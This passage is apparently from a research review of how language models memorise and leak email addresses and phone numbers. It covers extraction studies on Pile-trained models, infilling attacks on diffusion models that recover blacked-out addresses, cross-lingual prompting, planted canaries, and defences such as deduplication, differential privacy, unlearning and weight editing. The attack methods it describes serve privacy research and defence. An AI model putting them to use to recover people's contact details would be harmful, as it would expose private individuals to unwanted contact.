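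Over all 63 runs, the models produced 1,843 verified email addresses and 1,091 verified phone numbers, about 2 per cent of the addresses and 4 per cent of the numbers on the reference list. For phone numbers, prompting with known real text worked better than the blank header, producing 180 per run from GPT-J-6B compared with 76.

An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues reported 245 email addresses from GPT-Neo-1.3B without verifying them. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the test, address-shaped strings outnumbered verified addresses by about 60 to one. Counting all well-formed output as leaked data will therefore overstate what the model has stored, possibly by a great deal.

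A verified address may no longer work. The Enron emails are about 25 years old, and many of the mailboxes must have closed. Many unverified addresses may also be live, because the reference list covers only addresses from the Enron emails. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats.

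Phone numbers are harder to verify than email addresses, because many ten-digit strings are something else. Subramani and colleagues wrote a program to find American phone numbers in the Pile, with rules to discard serial numbers, patent numbers and obvious placeholders, and then checked a sample by hand. The program flagged about 1.28 million strings without a country code, of which they estimate only 278,000 were phone numbers. One frequent false match is the largest whole number that many programs can store, which has ten digits and begins with a Dallas area code. A generated string can therefore match the training data without ever having been anyone's phone number, so counts of verified phone numbers are less reliable than counts of verified email addresses.

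Luo and colleagues got much lower rates from a different set of models. The mGPT models they tested were trained on mC4, a public, searchable collection of web pages in many languages. They used general requests for lists of email addresses or phone numbers and collected 20,000 continuations for each language and type of detail. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 140 real email addresses (a success rate of 0.29 per cent) and 2,074 real phone numbers (0.28 per cent). The paper calls this leakage negligible. The rate is negligible and gives an attacker little to work with, but many people could still receive calls on those 2,074 numbers.

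### Size and repetition

Four of the models Makhlouf and colleagues tested belong to the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ only in size. With blank headers, the number of verified email addresses per run rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. From 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, model size grew about ninefold and the number of verified addresses about fortyfold. The share of generated addresses that were real also rose, from 0.3 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 4.1 per cent in the largest, and GPT-J-6B reached 7.5 per cent.

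Subramani and colleagues extended the tests to larger models in the same family, up to 6.9 billion parameters. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the original text preceding each of 483 hand-checked details from across the Pile. The 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.3 per cent of the email addresses exactly. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 19.6 per cent, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model did no better. These rates are well above those of Huang and colleagues, probably because Huang and colleagues excluded every address that followed Enron's standard pattern, whereas Subramani and colleagues kept whatever their program found. Model size made no clear difference for phone numbers. The largest model got 3.3 per cent right, which is only two out of 61.

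How often a detail appears in the training data seems to matter even more than the size of the model. Makhlouf and colleagues counted the appearances of every email address in their reference list and checked which ones turned up in at least one of the 63 runs:

| Appearances in the training data | Addresses | Produced at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
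| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The share of addresses that turned up in the outputs barely changed until an address had appeared about a dozen times in the training data, and then it climbed fast. An address that had appeared once had about a one in 600 chance of turning up anywhere in 315,000 outputs. Phone numbers followed the same curve, from 1.4 per cent for those seen once to 26.3 per cent for those seen 46 times or more.

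The table probably measures mostly memory, but some of the 26.9 per cent may come from guessing. This study kept the addresses at Enron's own domain, which Huang and colleagues had excluded, and Enron employees are likely to be the people who appear most often in an archive of their mail. The model may therefore have learned Enron's address format thoroughly and applied it to common first names and surnames. A rule baseline or a list of Enron staff missing from the Pile would have helped to show how much of the score came from this, but the experiment included neither.

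### Telling recall from completion

Subramani and colleagues scored the parts of each contact detail separately, which is one way to tell the two apart. Their largest model reproduced the local part of 26.2 per cent of email addresses, the domain of 30.8 per cent, and both parts of 19.6 per cent. In about 24 of the 214 sampled addresses, then, the model named the right firm or mail provider but the wrong mailbox. Mail sent to such an address goes to a domain that people use, and the mailbox may belong to someone else. The gap is wider for phone numbers, where the model got the area code right for 19.7 per cent but the whole number for only 3.3 per cent.

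Luo and colleagues argued much more strongly that models complete contact details from clues in the prompt. They gathered names, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages and gave the mGPT models the 100 tokens that preceded each detail. The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent). By their measure of overlap, the prompts for the correct email addresses already contained 90 per cent of the address on average, compared with 50 per cent for the addresses the model missed. Many of the reproduced phone numbers followed a fax number or an office extension that differed from them by a digit or two.

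When the prompts gave a name, and in some cases the person's phone number too, the same model produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06 per cent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses in which the part before the @ sign was nearly always the person's name. Correct phone numbers were rarer still, and all were Russian. The researchers found that the owners had put their phone numbers in their email addresses, which were in the prompts.

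Their strongest evidence is a comparison with 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap between prompt and answer, the models succeeded about as often with these as with details they had trained on. Huang and colleagues had found a much larger difference, six against 40.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Addresses repeat often in the Enron archive, and judging by the repetition table, they must appear a dozen or more times before a model recalls any of them. Addresses scattered over the web probably repeat less, so a sample would contain few that the model could recall. Huang and colleagues also used a prompt that resembled the training text, while Luo and colleagues used plain wording in the tests with names.

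A test that counts only low-overlap successes as memory is also biased, because it excludes every address built from its owner's name, including any that the model did store. If a model had memorized tilda.marrowick from 100 copies of an email signature, the test would count it as completion. Makhlouf and colleagues err the other way, counting any address in the reference list as a leak however the model produced it. For a given model and set of prompts, the number of memorized addresses should lie between the two counts, which can differ widely for addresses with an obvious pattern.

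### Models that fill gaps in text

All the models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts from a text in which some positions are masked, or blank, and fills the blanks over a number of steps, sometimes filling several at once. It can use the words after a blank as well as those before it.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same web text and then on the Enron emails. They prompted both models with the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses, leaving out prompts that contained another email address because it might reveal a pattern. An address counted as memorised if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of producing it. The ordinary model had memorised 213 addresses and the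 diffusion model 16. LLaDA-8B, a much larger diffusion model trained on about 150 times as much text, had memorised 179 after the same training on the Enron emails.

Those figures are for models that filled one blank per step. When they filled all the blanks at once, the smaller diffusion model's count fell from 16 to zero and LLaDA's from 179 to 9, because a model chooses tokens independently when it fills them in the same step. Suppose a model has learned that either heron62 or maple17 belongs in a gap, with equal probability, and that each consists of two tokens, a word and a number. If it fills both blanks at once, it writes heron62 a quarter of the time, maple17 a quarter of the time, and heron17 or maple62, which it has never seen, the other half. If it fills one blank first, it can take that choice into account when it fills the second, so it writes heron62 half the time and never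 mixes the two. The paper proves more generally that, for a fixed order of filling, splitting the work into smaller steps can't lower the chance of an exact match, provided that more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to get right. Developers like to fill many blanks at once because it is fast. In this example, doing so also turns some recalled addresses into invented ones, which protects the owner of heron62 but may send mail to whoever has heron17.

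Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, object that testing diffusion models with only the text before an address understates how much they can reveal. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and another diffusion model, Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron messages, going through them five times. They then took 100-token passages, gave the models half of each and had them fill in the rest. LLaDA recovered 1.95 per cent of the hidden email addresses when given the first half of a passage and 6.33 per cent when given the first and last quarters.

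They also tried masking only the address. Someone could do this if they had a copy of a document with the contact details blacked out, such as one released by court order, and access to a model trained on the original. LLaDA filled in 40.5 per cent of the email addresses exactly and Dream 10.8 per cent. For phone numbers the figures were 28.9 and 35.8 per cent. LLaDA got one or two tokens wrong on another 6.8 per cent of the email addresses. A single wrong token is enough to send a message to a different mailbox, though a partial score would treat these as near successes.

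The comparison with an ordinary model is closer than either study's headline suggests. After the same fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B produced 35.9 per cent of the email addresses from the preceding text alone, compared with 16.3 per cent for LLaDA. So the finding that Luo and colleagues reported for diffusion models holds when both kinds of model are given the same text. LLaDA overtakes LLaMA-2 only when it is given the text on both sides of the address. When Wang and Asokan generated 16 candidates with LLaMA-2 and used the text after the address to choose among them, its score rose to about 50 per cent.

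Fine-tuning on 10,000 Enron messages raised the share of masked email addresses that LLaDA filled in correctly from 1.4 to 40.5 per cent, and the share of phone numbers from 0.3 to 28.9 per cent. Wang and Asokan overstate the email result a little when they take it as proof that the model was recalling strings instead of guessing plausible ones. The messages teach the model particular addresses, but also how Enron and its business partners construct them, which would help it guess the addresses of people whose messages were not among the 10,000. Testing on messages held back from the fine-tuning would have separated recall from this kind of guessing. The phone numbers are better evidence of recall because no company convention predicts the last four digits of somebody's number, though the text around the gap may sometimes contain a similar one.

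### Prompts in another language

If a model has stored an address as part of an English text, prompting it with a French version of that text might not make it produce the address. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, using English web pages from the Pile. They took 4,695 passages that lead up to an email address and 3,000 that lead up to a phone number, and had a language model translate them closely into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To check that the translations weren't in the tested models' training data, they searched the web for 200 of each type and found no match.

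GPT-J-6B, which was trained mostly on English, completed 726 of the email addresses correctly from the English text and between 108 and 121 from the translations. Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model, completed only 328 from the English text but far more than GPT-J from the translations, ranging from 193 in German to 227 in Spanish. For phone numbers, GPT-J completed 495 correctly in English and 21 or fewer in the other languages. Llama 3.2 3B, the best multilingual model on phone numbers, completed 388 in English, 111 each in French and Spanish, and 55 in German.

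Changing the wording reduced correct answers more than changing the language did. An English paraphrase, which kept the topic and general meaning but changed the sentences and the order in which people and things were mentioned, cut the number of correct email addresses to between a quarter and a third of the original. A paraphrase in another language cut it to about a tenth. For the multilingual models, a faithful French translation worked better than an English paraphrase. Nazare and colleagues also found that these models' internal activity for the English original was more similar to that for a close translation than to that for an English paraphrase, especially in the middle layers. German phone numbers were an exception. They conclude that multilingual models store the content in a form that can be accessed from several languages.

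That may be so, but the study doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation. Names, company names, web addresses and digits stay the same in translation, so a model can build an email address from a name and a firm's website, or adapt a nearby fax number, as well from French as from English. If such completions made up a larger share of Qwen's 328 successes than of GPT-J's 726, Qwen would keep more of its successes in translation even if neither model could recall anything across languages. The paraphrases are some evidence against this, because they should also leave the names in place. But they reorder the text too, and may move a name or website away from the end of the prompt, where it helps most. Scoring each prompt for overlap with the answer would largely settle the question.

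The study's tables also record how often the models wrote any email address, right or wrong. In French, GPT-J wrote one 2,811 times and was right 121 times. As in the 2022 experiment, nobody looked up whose addresses the other 2,690 were.

### From open models to commercial chatbots

A researcher with a searchable training set can check whether a generated address appears in it. To tell whether the model recalled the address or completed it from a pattern, the researcher also needs a comparison with similar addresses the model never saw, and a rule baseline to show how well patterns alone can do. Huang and colleagues had both in 2022, but they reported the comparison only for prompts without a domain and the baseline only for prompts with one. None of the later studies combines the two.

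Even a perfect version of this experiment would be weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The Pile models date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest model in these tests with publicly searchable training data has 13 billion parameters. The method also works best on models whose makers took little care over personal information. Subramani and colleagues considered testing OLMo, a more recent open model, but its developers had filtered the training data for contact details, which leaves much less to find.

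Projecting the trends forward doesn't help much either, because their effects conflict. Larger models recalled more in nearly every test. Judging by the repetition table, removing duplicates should reduce recall, and filtering should too. Neither step stops a model from learning how firms build addresses, and a more capable model may well learn this better. Post-training also changes how often the model answers, and a chatbot with a search tool may not need to guess.

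Outsiders can't check most of this for commercial systems, because the companies don't publish their training data. The same is true of some models that anyone can download. Nazare and colleagues could confirm that GPT-J had trained on their web pages. For Llama and Qwen, they had to infer it because the models kept getting the addresses right, but a model that is good at completing patterns would do that too.

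## Experiments that add, remove or edit addresses in training data

Researchers who query a finished model can't control its training data, so they can easily mistake some other difference between common and rare addresses for the effect of repetition. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random which details to put in the training data and how many times to include each one. The details the model saw then differ only by chance from those it didn't.

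The ideal experiment compares two models whose training data differs by a single address. Suppose one model is trained on an archive that includes an email from Tilda Marrowick, and the other on the same archive without it. If her address is heron62@example.com and only the first model writes it, her email is the cause. If her address is tilda.marrowick@example.com, the first model might write it with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.49, because the second can still follow her firm's address pattern. Her email then adds only 0.06 to the probability, so deleting it would hardly reduce her exposure.

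Training a large model twice for every address would cost far too much, so researchers plant many details at once, work with small models, or fine-tune an existing model.

### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed the basic method in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news, then trained a small network to predict the text one character at a time. When they typed the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the network supplied the remaining digits. The network had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store all five megabytes of news, and the researchers stopped training before its predictions on new text began to get worse.

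They called a planted secret a canary. To measure how well a network had memorised one, they compared it with every other secret they could have planted in the same format. Sorting all of these by the probability that the network gives them puts the canary at some rank, where rank 1 is the most probable. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Suppose the canary is the sentence "Tilda Marrowick's number ends in 4821". There are 10,000 possible endings, and log₂ of 10,000 is about 13.3. If the model gives 4821 a higher probability than any other ending, the rank is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the exposure is 13.3, the highest possible. At rank 100, whose logarithm is about 6.6, the exposure is also about 6.6. At rank 5,000, halfway down the list, the exposure is 1, which is typical for an ending the model has never seen. Each extra point of exposure halves the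 number of guesses someone would need to reach the right ending by working down the list.

In one test, the researchers added a random nine-digit number to the training data once, and the model ranked it as the most likely of a billion candidates. The second and third candidates each differed from it by one digit, and the second was about a fifteenth as likely. If a model stores phone numbers the same way, its near misses will tend to be neighbouring numbers with the same prefix, many of which will be in service.

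A secret can have the top rank and still never appear in an ordinary reply. In this test the planted number began with 2, but the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding got the first digit wrong. The researchers recovered the number in about 100,000 queries, instead of a billion, by keeping a list of partial strings and always extending the most probable ones.

Exposure measures memorisation only because the canary is random, so no candidate has an advantage before training. An address built from a name is easier to predict. A model not trained on tilda.marrowick would probably still rank it near the top of all possible local parts, giving it high exposure without any memorisation. The only way to isolate memorisation of such addresses is to compare the model with one trained without them.

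Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. They planted random word sequences between one and 10,000 times in a training set of about a billion sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of the sequences planted least often. Planting a sequence 10,000 times raised its exposure only to 10, which made it about 1,000 times as probable as a random alternative but still far too improbable to extract.

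### How later training brings out earlier addresses

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, tested for memorisation repeatedly during training, whereas researchers usually test once, at the end. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, once each, after checking that the model didn't already produce them. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and gave each copy 25,000 prompts of ten tokens taken at random from web pages. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in the output and was in the training data.

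The model produced some addresses at the first check after seeing them, and later forgot some of those. It produced others only at a later check. Borkar and colleagues call the second pattern *assisted memorisation* because they suspected that other text seen in the meantime had helped. It accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses, and late in training it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. They also found it in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and found less of it in smaller versions of GPT-2.

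The researchers tested whether the late addresses simply needed more training of any kind. They took four of them, went back to the point where the model had first seen each one, and continued training on different text for as long as the address had originally taken to appear. They did this seven times for each address. The model produced the address in only about 36 per cent of the trials, so the content of the later text mattered, although more than one text could make an address appear.

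The proposed explanation is that later text repeats pieces of the earlier address. Suppose a model is trained on tilda.marrowick@example.com early on and doesn't reproduce it. It is then trained on messages from theo.marrowick and tilda.frost at the same firm. These messages don't contain Tilda Marrowick's address, but they make "tilda", "marrowick" and the domain more probable, so the model may now produce the old address.

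To test the explanation, Borkar and colleagues took the 177 addresses that had emerged late across five training runs. For each address, they deleted everything in the intervening text that matched the names in it, then repeated that stretch of training. After this, the models no longer produced 167 of the 177 addresses. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but a control that deleted the same amount of unrelated text would make it stronger, because addresses on the edge of being extractable may drop out after almost any change.

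They also asked why one address emerges when another with the same first name doesn't. To distinguish 192 late-emerging addresses from 886 others that shared a first name with one of them but never emerged, they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features counted how often pieces of the address, its surname and its domain occurred in the training text. Runs of two tokens shared with the most recent text had by far the largest weight, 7.0. The frequency of the domain had a weight of 1.7, and the frequency of the surname in earlier text 1.2. Runs of four tokens shared with earlier text had a weight of −2.3, so they lowered the predicted probability that an address would emerge.

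The regression found 87.4 per cent of the addresses that emerged late, and 93.7 per cent of the addresses it picked out had emerged late. The sample had three negative examples for every positive one. In a real training set, where only a tiny fraction of addresses ever emerge, the same regression would raise many more false alarms.

It isn't clear how much of this is memory. Training on theo.marrowick and tilda.frost also teaches a model the firm's address pattern, and a model that combines familiar first names, surnames and domains will sometimes produce an address from its training data by chance. Borkar and colleagues could have estimated how often this happens by leaving some Enron addresses out of training and counting how many the model wrote anyway. Without that count, some of the addresses attributed to assisted memorisation may be ones the model assembled from parts. Either way,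 a model that passes a privacy check today can start producing people's real addresses after fine-tuning on data about other people.

### Adding and removing other people's addresses

The same study tested the effect of adding more people's data. The researchers divided their addresses into ten equal groups and trained ten models, the first on one group, the second on two, and so on up to all ten. They prompted every model in the same way and sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, while the model trained on all of them produced 283, about five times as many.

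People whose addresses were already in the training data also became more exposed. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on more groups produced more of the original addresses than a model trained only on the original groups. In the most extreme case, the number rose about 7.5-fold. Part of the increase may occur because text with more addresses teaches a model to write addresses more often, which gives every stored address more chances to appear.

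Removing some addresses from the training data had the less expected effect of making the model produce others. The researchers collected every address that a model produced under greedy decoding, deleted those addresses from the training data, and fine-tuned again from the same starting point. They repeated this with the addresses that each new model produced, and it took four rounds before the same 25,000 prompts produced no more. Earlier work on image classifiers had found the same behaviour and named it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorised examples exposes another.

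Training involves some randomness, so two models can differ even if they learn from the same data. Borkar and colleagues therefore trained five more models on the full data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The newly exposed addresses were already relatively probable in the original model, so it seems to have been close to producing them.

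So if Marrowick has her address deleted, the model may output a colleague's address instead. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would still output hers. It counts an address as extracted only if the address is in the training data, so it would miss a deleted address that the model rebuilt from a name and a pattern. The prompts were also random scraps of web text, which would rarely lead a model to produce a particular person's address.

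### Invented biographies in larger models

Fine-tuning on a small data set may exaggerate these effects compared with training a model from scratch on most of the web. To find out, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. They trained two versions for each combination of model and data size, one on the web text alone and one with extra passages inserted. The inserted passages make up less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

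Some of the insertions are short biographies of invented people, written to a template. Each gives a name, nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. Each biography was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The biographies left out show how well a model can guess details it was not trained on, a comparison that most of the studies of finished models lacked.

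The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about the person. The best informed had the whole biography except for one detail. Others had only the text before that detail, only the name and nationality, or only the name. The attackers either let the model write the missing detail or chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability, out of ten to fifteen. With the best-informed attacker, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly every time about biographies that appeared just 16 times in its training data. Success fell considerably when the attacker had only the name, which agrees with the earlier finding that models memorise addresses much more readily than they associate them with people.

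Even the models trained without any biographies often wrote the right nationality after a name, because names are clues to nationality. A model can likewise guess a first.last address from a name, and an experiment can show this by including a matching control model.

When a prompt gave only the name and nationality, the models generally did worse on details that came later in the biography, because the prompt skipped more of the text that had originally led up to them. But they wrote email addresses accurately from every kind of prompt. When the models had to choose among options, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address for 86 per cent of the most repeated biographies, even though the wrong addresses closely resembled it.

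A model could write a random identifier when given the text that preceded it, but not when given only a name. With only a name, it tended to continue with a generic remark about the person. When given a person's name, nationality and a list of possible occupations, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, even for biographies that appeared often in their training data.

Wei and colleagues report the difference but don't explain it. The owner's name is the obvious possible explanation. They sampled the email addresses at random, but if they sampled from addresses built from the name, any prompt containing the name would reveal much of the address. Another possibility is that a prompt about email narrows what can follow, so the model writes an address instead of a generic sentence. Comparing success on addresses inserted 256 times with success on those never inserted,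 for each kind of prompt, would show how much the name contributes.

### Repetition and timing

Random insertion also settles whether repetition causes recall, which Huang and colleagues' results could only suggest. In Wei and colleagues' experiment the only systematic difference between biographies is the number of copies. One of their tests asks how well a model's probabilities distinguish biographies that it saw from those it didn't. The score is the chance that an inserted biography fits the model better than one left out, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

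| Times inserted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A biography that appeared once in the training data left hardly any trace, but one that appeared 64 times left an unmistakable trace in the larger model. Detecting a trace is easier than getting a model to write an address, so the scores overstate how many details an outsider could get. Even so, repetition clearly causes memorisation, and larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text.

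With the same number of copies of a secret, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. As in Smart Compose, memorisation depends on how often a secret appears relative to the rest of the training data.

Six more models with 1 billion parameters saw the insertions during only part of their training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, the researchers could extract more of the inserted data than when they spread the same insertions over all of training. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should place sensitive data early in training, so that the model has time to forget it.

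Borkar and colleagues' experiments are a reason to be wary of this advice, because addresses that a model had forgotten sometimes came back when later text shared fragments with them. Wei and colleagues say their tests set only a lower limit on what a model has memorised. Neither team fine-tuned the early-exposure models on text full of similar names, a test that would show whether forgotten addresses are gone or just hard to reach.

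### Removing duplicates

If repetition drives recall, keeping only one copy of each document should reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often than models trained on the original data. They counted memorised text in general, not contact details specifically. Wei and colleagues' scores suggest that deduplication would also help with personal details, since cutting a biography from 64 copies to one would lower its detection from almost certain to near chance.

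Deduplication removes repeated documents, but an address can recur in documents that are otherwise different. Marrowick's signature, for example, might appear at the end of a hundred separate emails. Wei and colleagues tested something similar by training models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. The best-informed attacker did a little worse against the 8-billion-parameter model, picking the right detail 89 per cent of the time instead of 100. But the attacker who had only a name did better than against exact copies, at least for the most repeated biographies. A model seems to learn the link between a person and a detail from varied wording, and to learn a passage from exact copies. Deduplication that removes only exact copies could therefore leave the repetition that most helps an attacker who has only a name.

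Every address in Borkar and colleagues' data occurred only once, but models still produced some of them after fine-tuning.

Deduplication has little effect on pattern-based guesses. If a firm has a hundred employees with first.last addresses, all hundred addresses are different, so deduplication keeps them all. The model still learns the pattern and can still build tilda.marrowick.

### Deleting contact details from the data

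A developer can go further and remove contact details altogether. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering training data aggressively and anonymising what remains. They make a good case that memorisation is a problem, having found that models memorised more of these details as training went on. But they didn't train a model on filtered data, so they didn't measure how well their recommendations work.

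No filter finds every sensitive string. Carlini and colleagues point out that these strings come in unknown formats and with typing errors. They tried an automatic method that trained two networks on separate halves of the data and deleted any sentence that one predicted much better than the other, on the theory that only a network trained on a secret would predict it well. The method missed some secrets. It can't detect a secret that occurs in both halves, as a frequently used email address is likely to.

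For a detail like heron62, thorough deletion before training is the most reliable remedy, because a model can't recall text it wasn't trained on. Deletion is less effective for tilda.marrowick, which a model can guess from a name and a pattern. If a developer removes only the addresses of people who ask, the model can still learn the pattern from everyone else's. If the developer removes all addresses, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but the data still contains names, firms' domains and sentences that explain how to write to the staff. A user can also supply an example by putting a colleague's address in the prompt. None of these studies trained a model without any addresses and then asked it for one, so it isn't known how well such a model would guess.

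Deletion is harder once a model exists. Retraining without the data is the most reliable method, but it takes the most computation. *Unlearning* methods instead adjust the existing weights. Wei and colleagues tested three of these on their 8-billion-parameter model, trying to erase half of the biographies it had been trained on 256 times and keep the other half. All three methods weakened the model's knowledge of both halves, and none matched a model trained without the erased biographies. If the same happened with email addresses, erasing one person's address would also damage the model's knowledge of similar people's addresses, and some of those people may want customers to find them.

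### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single example instead of searching for sensitive ones. It requires that, for any possible output,

P(output, trained with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(output, trained without it) + δ

Here a smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To meet the requirement, the training software caps each example's influence on the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide what remains of that influence.

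If ε is 0.65, e^ε is about 1.9. Suppose a model trained without Marrowick's email would have a one-in-a-million chance of writing heron62. Training on that email once could raise the chance to at most about two in a million. The guarantee weakens with repetition because it covers one example at a time. If ten emails contain the address, the factor can grow from 1.9 to e^6.5, or about 665.

Carlini and colleagues tested differential privacy on their small network with one planted number. With ordinary training, the number had an estimated exposure of 31 and they could extract it. With differential privacy at an ε of 0.65, the exposure was 1.1, about the same as for a number that wasn't in the training data. The network also predicted new text less well, with a loss of 1.69 instead of 1.17 (lower is better). When they reduced the noise until ε was a billion, which guarantees nothing in theory,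 the loss was 1.26 and the exposure was still only 2.8. Three common techniques against overfitting had not stopped the network from memorising the number.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small model. Training with the software was also 10 to 100 times slower than usual. A test with one number in five megabytes of news is weak evidence of what drawbacks private training would have for a model with billions of parameters, or of how well it would protect an address that appears in hundreds of documents.

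Differential privacy can't prevent pattern-based guesses because its formula compares the model with one that never saw Marrowick's email, and that model already writes tilda.marrowick with a probability of 0.49. The method is designed to let a model learn what many examples have in common, including how a firm builds its addresses. A guess based on that pattern complies with the guarantee even when it is correct.

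### Editing memorised addresses out of a model

In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) directly edit the weights of a trained model. They first find the contact details that the model reproduces when given the 200 tokens that preceded them in the training data. For each one, they choose a harmless dummy, such as a made-up address, and edit the weights so that the model produces the dummy instead when given the same text.

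The method relies on a view of the network as a stack of layers that each add something to a running total, from which the model predicts the next token. Each layer contains a matrix of weights that works somewhat like a lookup table, with internal signals called keys going in and others called values coming out. The software calculates what the final total would have to be for the model to write the dummy. It then divides the necessary change among the layers according to how much each one contributed to the original address. For each layer, the change to the matrix is

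Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

K* contains the keys for the private passages, V₀* contains the values those keys produce now, and V* contains the values wanted instead. K₀ contains keys from ordinary Wikipedia text. The bracketed term at the end keeps the change small wherever it would disturb that ordinary text.

The researchers tested the method on three models trained on the Pile, using 3,333 email addresses from the Enron corpus and 4,503 phone numbers from web pages. The table shows how many correct details each model produced before and after editing. In the first two columns of results, the prompt was 200 tokens of the original text. In the last, it was only a name in the most effective of four templates.

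| Model | Email addresses, from original text | Phone numbers, from original text | Email addresses, from a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 179 → 0 | 34 → 1 | 16 → 0 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 286 → 1 | 74 → 2 | 40 → 0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 537 → 0 | 161 → 5 | 68 → 0 |

Even before editing, no prompt containing only a name had produced a correct phone number. The protection also held for shorter extracts of the original text. By contrast, a rival method called GRACE stopped nearly all of GPT-J's leaks for the exact prompts used in the edit, but when the researchers shortened those prompts to 100 tokens, the model still produced 386 of the original 476 addresses.

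After Ruzzetti and colleagues edited email addresses, phone numbers and web links together, GPT-J scored the same as before on tests of common sense and slightly worse on one test of predicting the last word of a passage. They didn't check whether the edit harmed contact details that ought to stay, such as a firm's public enquiries address. Wei and colleagues found that other methods did damage neighbouring facts in this way. The edit also requires the original training text, which outsiders rarely have.

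The onion effect could undo the benefit, so the researchers looked for details that the edited GPT-J produced and the original hadn't. With 200-token prompts, they found 56, including 39 email addresses, but none was the right one for its prompt. This suggests that editing doesn't create new leaks to people who ask about a particular person, though it doesn't rule out that some of the details were real and belonged to someone else.

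Before editing, GPT-J wrote an email address in response to 2,951 of the 200-token prompts, and 537 of those addresses were correct. The edit targeted only the 537, so there was no reason to expect it to stop the model from writing the 2,414 incorrect addresses, any of which might reach a stranger.

The sample dummy address in the paper uses an ordinary domain that isn't reserved for documentation. If a chatbot gave it out in place of hundreds of real addresses, one mailbox could receive all the mail. An address at example.com would avoid this.

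The edit's effect on completion is less clear. Prompts with only a name produced 68 correct addresses before the edit and none after it, and some of those 68 probably followed a pattern. Perhaps the edit overrode the pattern only for the people it covered, or perhaps the model now writes the dummy address whenever a prompt looks like an email header. The second behavior would reduce guessing about everybody, including people whose addresses were never in the data. A test could distinguish the two by asking the edited model about names the edit didn't cover and comparing its answers with a rule baseline, but Ruzzetti and colleagues don't report one.

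## Tests of commercial chatbots

Outsiders can question a commercial chatbot, but they can't search its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* of December 2025, part of an index of AI developers' transparency, gave OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires that data. The company had named only broad sources, such as public information on the internet and material from partners and users. Testers therefore have to infer that a chatbot is recalling contact details when it gives correct ones that would not follow from a pattern.

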